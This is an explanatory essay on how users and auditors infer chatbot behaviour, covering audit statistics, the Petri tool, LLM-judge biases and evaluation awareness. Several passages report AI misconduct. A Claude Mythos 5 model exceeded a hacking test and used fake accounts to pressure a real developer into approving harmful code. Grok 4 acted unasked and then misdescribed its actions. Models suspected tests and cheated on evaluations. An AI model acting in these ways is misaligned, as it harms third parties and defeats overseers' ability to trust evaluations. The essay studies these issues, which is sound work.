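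The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault occasionally made Claude produce very unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third was in the software that turns the model's calculations into instructions for a type of chip, and it could make Claude miss the most likely next word.

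The users were therefore right that something was wrong, and they noticed it when the company's own tests had not. Anthropic said that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also said that the first complaints were hard to tell from the usual grumbling, and that it began investigating when complaints grew more frequent and persistent. A sustained rise in complaints from many people is much harder to explain by bad luck than a single complaint is.

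Users were less good at explaining what they had noticed. If Anthropic's account is correct, nobody had decided to make Claude worse, and the model had not changed. The first fault tended to affect the same people repeatedly, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. One programmer could therefore accurately report a lasting decline while a colleague accurately reported none.

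This case makes users' complaints look reliable because there was a fault. Readers can't tell how reliable such complaints are without also counting the waves of complaints after which nobody found a fault, and companies have little reason to publish those. The explanation also comes from the company under suspicion, the only party with access to its servers.

### Character, fault or misjudgement

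When a chatbot disappoints someone, they can conclude that its character has changed, that something has broken, or that they misjudged it from the start. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines how people choose between these explanations. The researchers used a language model to find posts about losing or leaving an AI companion in five Reddit communities, then analysed about 800 of them closely.

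Many of these users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. One wrote of the company that "they tear my companion apart piece by piece". On this view, the character is unchanged but trapped behind new restrictions, so it makes sense to try to rescue it. Some users tried to use saved conversations and descriptions to carry its "essence" to another service. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) also found that people added instructions or changed platforms to preserve a companion after an update. Other users blamed the companion and wrote as if a partner had left them. People who described the companion in less human terms mostly asked whether anyone else was having the same problem.

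According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who think the loss is reversible keep trying to repair it, while those who think it is final tend to look back and accept it. Their summary table fits this poorly, because it lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response in all seven patterns they describe, including the one they call irreversible. The analysis also can't show that the explanation a user chose caused the grief, since grief may instead lead people to look for someone to blame.

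None of the seven patterns is about users who decided that they had misjudged the companion all along. People who reach that conclusion may leave without posting, but long-term users also have good reason to reject it. Someone who has had 200 satisfying conversations has strong evidence that the chatbot was once as good as she thought, so a sudden run of bad ones suggests that the chatbot has changed. The tenant, by contrast, has seen only two answers worth judging, so if the third is poor, the most likely explanation is that her first impression was too generous.

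The explanation a system or company offers for a failure can influence how people revise their impression. Researchers distinguish failures of competence, such as a wrong sum, from failures of integrity, such as a lie. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* also distinguishes finding an act wrong from blaming someone for it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot disobeyed a person's directions and then gave a reason. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside causes and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. For errors of competence, showing an ability to find and fix the problem works better than promising to improve, according to research reviewed in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026). In one study it cites, agents that corrected their own mistakes seemed more capable than agents that made none.

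A company would therefore most like its customers to believe a technical explanation, whether or not it is true. Anthropic's account is more convincing than a bare apology because it gives dates, rates and mechanisms, some of which users could compare with what they had seen. For example, Thai characters in an English reply are hard to mistake for a change in the chatbot's character.

The tenant could do a smaller check herself by asking the chatbot an old question again several times, each in a new conversation. If the answers are as good as before, her recent trouble was probably bad luck or a harder question. If they are all worse, something in the system has probably changed. If they vary widely, the answer that first impressed her may have been lucky. She can do this only if she kept the old answer, and few people save a reply in case they doubt it later.

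## Whether auditors can do better than users

The tenant can check the chatbot by repeating an old question a few times, while an auditor asks it hundreds of questions and reports how often it behaves in a certain way. Auditors work for the companies that make chatbots, for governments and for independent groups. They have far more evidence than any user, but they too must infer what a system is like from the behavior they observe.

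### From a behaviour to a rate

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the tenant's chatbot tends to admit mistakes. "Admitting a mistake" is too vague to count, so the auditor first defines it as withdrawing an answer in the next reply after a user correctly points out an error. Apologising and then repeating the wrong total doesn't qualify. The auditor also counts how often the chatbot withdraws a correct answer.

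Next, the auditor writes perhaps 50 situations that could bring out the behaviour, covering sums, leases, recipes and dates, with both polite and angry users. A good chatbot may make too few mistakes to test, so the auditor may add a wrong answer to the conversation history, and the model then treats that answer as its own. Models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor runs each situation 20 times, giving 1,000 conversations. People or another language model mark each transcript against the definition. The auditor doesn't give the chatbot a personality questionnaire, since its answers would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

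Suppose the chatbot withdraws 95% of its wrong answers when challenged, but also 60% of its right ones. The tenant would call it honest, because she has only ever objected to a wrong total. The auditor, who knows both rates, can tell her that a withdrawal is weak evidence that she is right. If half of her future objections are correct, a withdrawal raises the chance that she is right only from 50% to 61%.

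### How many conversations are enough

Many audits look for failures that are rare, and a clean result can be less reassuring than it sounds. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
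|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If all *n* conversations in a large sample go well, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A user who has had 20 good conversations can't rule out that one in seven will go wrong. An auditor who has had 1,000 can rule out failure rates above about one in 330, but at that rate a product with a million conversations a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

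The formula assumes that each conversation is an independent sample of real use, but repeated runs of the same situation are not independent. Suppose a chatbot always fails in 5% of situations, perhaps those where the user is angry and the conversation is long, and never fails in the rest. The auditor's 50 situations have about an 8% chance of including none of that kind, however many times the auditor repeats them. If none of the 1,000 conversations contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore nearer 6%, the figure for 50 independent samples, than 0.3%. When failures cluster like this, auditors learn more from testing new situations than from repeating the same ones.

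The situations auditors test also have to resemble what users do. The models that Lu and colleagues studied kept their usual character during coding but drifted away from it in emotional conversations, so auditors who tested only coding would have missed the drift no matter how many tests they ran.

### An automated auditor

Anthropic says it automated auditing because people take a long time to read thousands of conversations, and models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool in which one language model audits another. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation. The auditor model acts it out with the model under test over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user.

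Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a large trial of the tool. Each tested model went through 181 situations with each of two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, producing 362 conversations. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every conversation, giving 1,086 scores per model. The design favours variety over repetition, which is the right choice if failures cluster. But the three scores for each conversation are not independent. If the judges' scores correlate at 0.8, the 1,086 scores estimate the average about as precisely as 418 independent scores would.

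Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best in that trial, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic looked at the transcripts and found that Grok 4 would do something nobody had asked for and then misdescribe it when questioned. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the finding shows how an audit can reveal a pattern of behavior. A user who caught Grok 4 in one false statement could not have told whether it was part of a pattern.

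Anthropic warns that Petri scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their size depends on how many of the situations could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. A deception score of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean there is a one-in-ten chance that the chatbot will lie to the tenant. The Anthropic and OpenAI models also ran with reasoning switched off in the trial, which was meant to produce more varied behaviour, so the results may not hold for someone who leaves it on.

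Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that an independent nonprofit later took over the tool's development, in May, when Petri 3.0 was released. The new version separates the auditor from the model under test, so researchers can adjust either one alone. The move answers the objection that a company was building the test for its own products, though Anthropic still decides how to use the tool on its own models and what to publish.

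### Rates from one in five to one in millions

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

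Nine of 43 runs is 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could be from about 11% to 35%, but even at 11% the result would not be a fluke.

Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission. The scan missed some transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

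Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. Neither is a general rate at which Claude breaks into outside systems. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached an outside system, and all four cases came from hacking tests built by the same partner. The models also differed. This fits Mischel's view that behaviour depends on the situation. A rate applies to a particular system in a particular kind of situation, so an auditor who reports the rate without the situation tells users very little.

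Audits of the most serious risks go beyond counting. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

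So the reassuring part of their verdict rests on the limits of what the model can do, which is little evidence about its character. Jurkovic and colleagues also called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

### When the system recognises the test

Audits have a counterpart to demand effects called evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion, correct or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an audit will make it look safer than it is in use.

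AI models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. In Anthropic's audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means the signs connect the awareness to a definite choice the model made. The shares for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026)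 objects that the company published these shares without estimating how much awareness changed the behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less than the effect on its behavior. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same either way. If it does, suspicion in 96% of conversations is harmless. But if suspicion makes a conversation worthless as evidence, an auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 conversations can count only those in which the model suspected nothing. If the model is suspicious in 43% of them, 570 count, and the failure rate could be as high as 0.5%. At 96%, only 40 count, and the limit rises to 7%. Even that may be too low, because the conversations that raised no suspicion may be the ones that gave the model no temptation to misbehave.

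Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. A dishonest cashier might normally steal on 20% of days but on only 2% of days when the manager is watching, while an honest one steals on 0.1% of watched days. If a cashier is equally likely to be either, a watched day without a theft raises the chance that he is honest to only just over 50%. A theft on a watched day makes it 95% likely that he is dishonest.

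After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI examined the defence that the model thought nothing in the test was real, and so was no more guilty than someone who shoots a character in a video game. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

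I think this advice is right, because a system that can talk itself into believing its targets are unreal may also do so outside a test. But the advice doesn't settle which disposition the auditor has found. Willingness to harm people and carelessness about whether they are real would both produce the attack, and they call for different remedies.

The same problem arises when behaviour improves. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The explanation could be better training or better recognition of tests, and more runs of the same test won't show which. Readers of the Castro essays faced a similar question when they had to judge whether an essay reflected its writer's views or the debate coach's instructions.

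Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic distinguishes cues that a situation is a test that come from the task itself, such as access to secret information, from avoidable ones, such as users who behave implausibly. It rewrote many of Petri's situations to include ordinary names, places and background, and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back unrealistic ones for rewriting.

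On Claude models, the median reduction in evaluation awareness, relative to the original rate, was 22% with the rewritten situations alone, 37% with the classifier alone, and 47% with both. However, the researchers could count only the cases where a model said in its reasoning that it suspected a test. They expect unspoken suspicion to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

Realism also had a drawback. Several models now took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that some models hadn't noticed the temptation, because the rewritten situations hid it among mundane details. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have mistaken this for restraint.

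A model could also pass a test without recognising it, if training has taught it to do well on the published tests in particular. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has done this. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which METR reviewed, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

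### Judges and manner

Someone still has to read the transcripts, and readers respond to manner. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a widely quoted ranking. In 2024 its researchers estimated how much of a chatbot's position was due to style, using a model of the form

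log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *q*₁ − *q*₂ + *w* × (difference in style)

where *a* is the probability that the first answer wins, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the strengths of the two chatbots, and *w* is the weight that voters give to features such as length, headings, lists and bold type. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, and some larger ones rose.

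The correction may go too far. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and the equation would treat that advantage as style. But the uncorrected ranking certainly rewards length, as did the people tested by Steyvers and colleagues. Even a million votes do not fix this, because more votes make the estimate more precise without removing any preference voters have for long answers.

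Models used as judges have similar biases. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested several in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list that added no information. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. When GPT-4 judged pairs of similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. There was also some evidence that models favoured their own answers, but not enough to be sure.

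These judges are long out of date, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that better models are harder to fool with padding. Auditors can also show each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. That is a good result if the experts were right, but they and the model may share a weakness for the same style.

Favouritism is harder to rule out in the Petri trial. The two models that did best came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also made both auditors and two of the three judges. Those models may well have been the best behaved, so this doesn't show bias. Using judges from three companies was a sensible precaution, and a ranking based only on the third judge, Gemini, would be a useful check.

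Small errors by a judge matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a share *r* of conversations contain a failure, and the judge catches a share *c* of the failures and wrongly flags a share *e* of the good conversations, the audit will report

*rc* + (1 − *r*)*e*

If 1% of conversations contain failures, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations will flag 2.9% of all conversations, and more than two-thirds of those flags will be false alarms. An auditor can correct for this by having people recheck a sample, as long as the judge has the same error rates with every model. But a chatbot's manner could change those rates. If a judge catches 90% of a blunt chatbot's failures but only 60% of a courteous one's, and the blunt chatbot fails 8% of the time and the courteous one 10%, the audit will show failure rates of about 7% and 6%, ignoring false alarms, and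 rank the two in the wrong order.

### Better evidence, familiar mistakes

The best argument for auditors is that they know the situation the chatbot is in. Users can't see the system prompt, but an auditor writes it, and can change one line and run the test again. An auditor can also find a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, which most users will never encounter.

Auditors can also check how a system got its result. They take a high score as a sign of competence, much as users do a fluent answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of its capability tests, so a high score may show only that a model found a way around the task. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, built a language-model tool to search its transcripts for cheating, and found models obtaining solutions and exploiting the way the test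 was scored. The tenant has no such record of how the chatbot interpreted her lease.

One argument that auditors do no better than users is that they may test for the wrong things. They look for deception, flattery and reckless initiative because people have these faults, but a chatbot's worst habit may be one that people don't have. In August 2025, users noticed that Claude's answers had become worse before Anthropic's own tests detected the decline. Auditors also generalise from the situations they happened to write, just as users generalise from the questions they happened to ask, but auditors report a confidence interval, which makes their conclusions look more reliable.

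Even after a long and expensive audit, somebody still has to form an overall judgement, which may itself be an impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest safety tests, describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that the decisions are mostly good ones.

The questions in a test also differ from the ones people bring, a gap that Vafa and colleagues described. The tenant's own sample is tiny, but it consists of questions the tenant actually asks.

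A user can use an audit and her own sample of answers to check each other. Suppose an audit finds that her chatbot answers 95% of tenancy questions correctly, and she has caught 3 mistakes in 20 answers. If the 95% applied to her questions, she would see 3 or more mistakes about 7.5% of the time. That probability is too high to reject the audit, but low enough to give her a reason to find out whether the audit's questions covered leases like hers.
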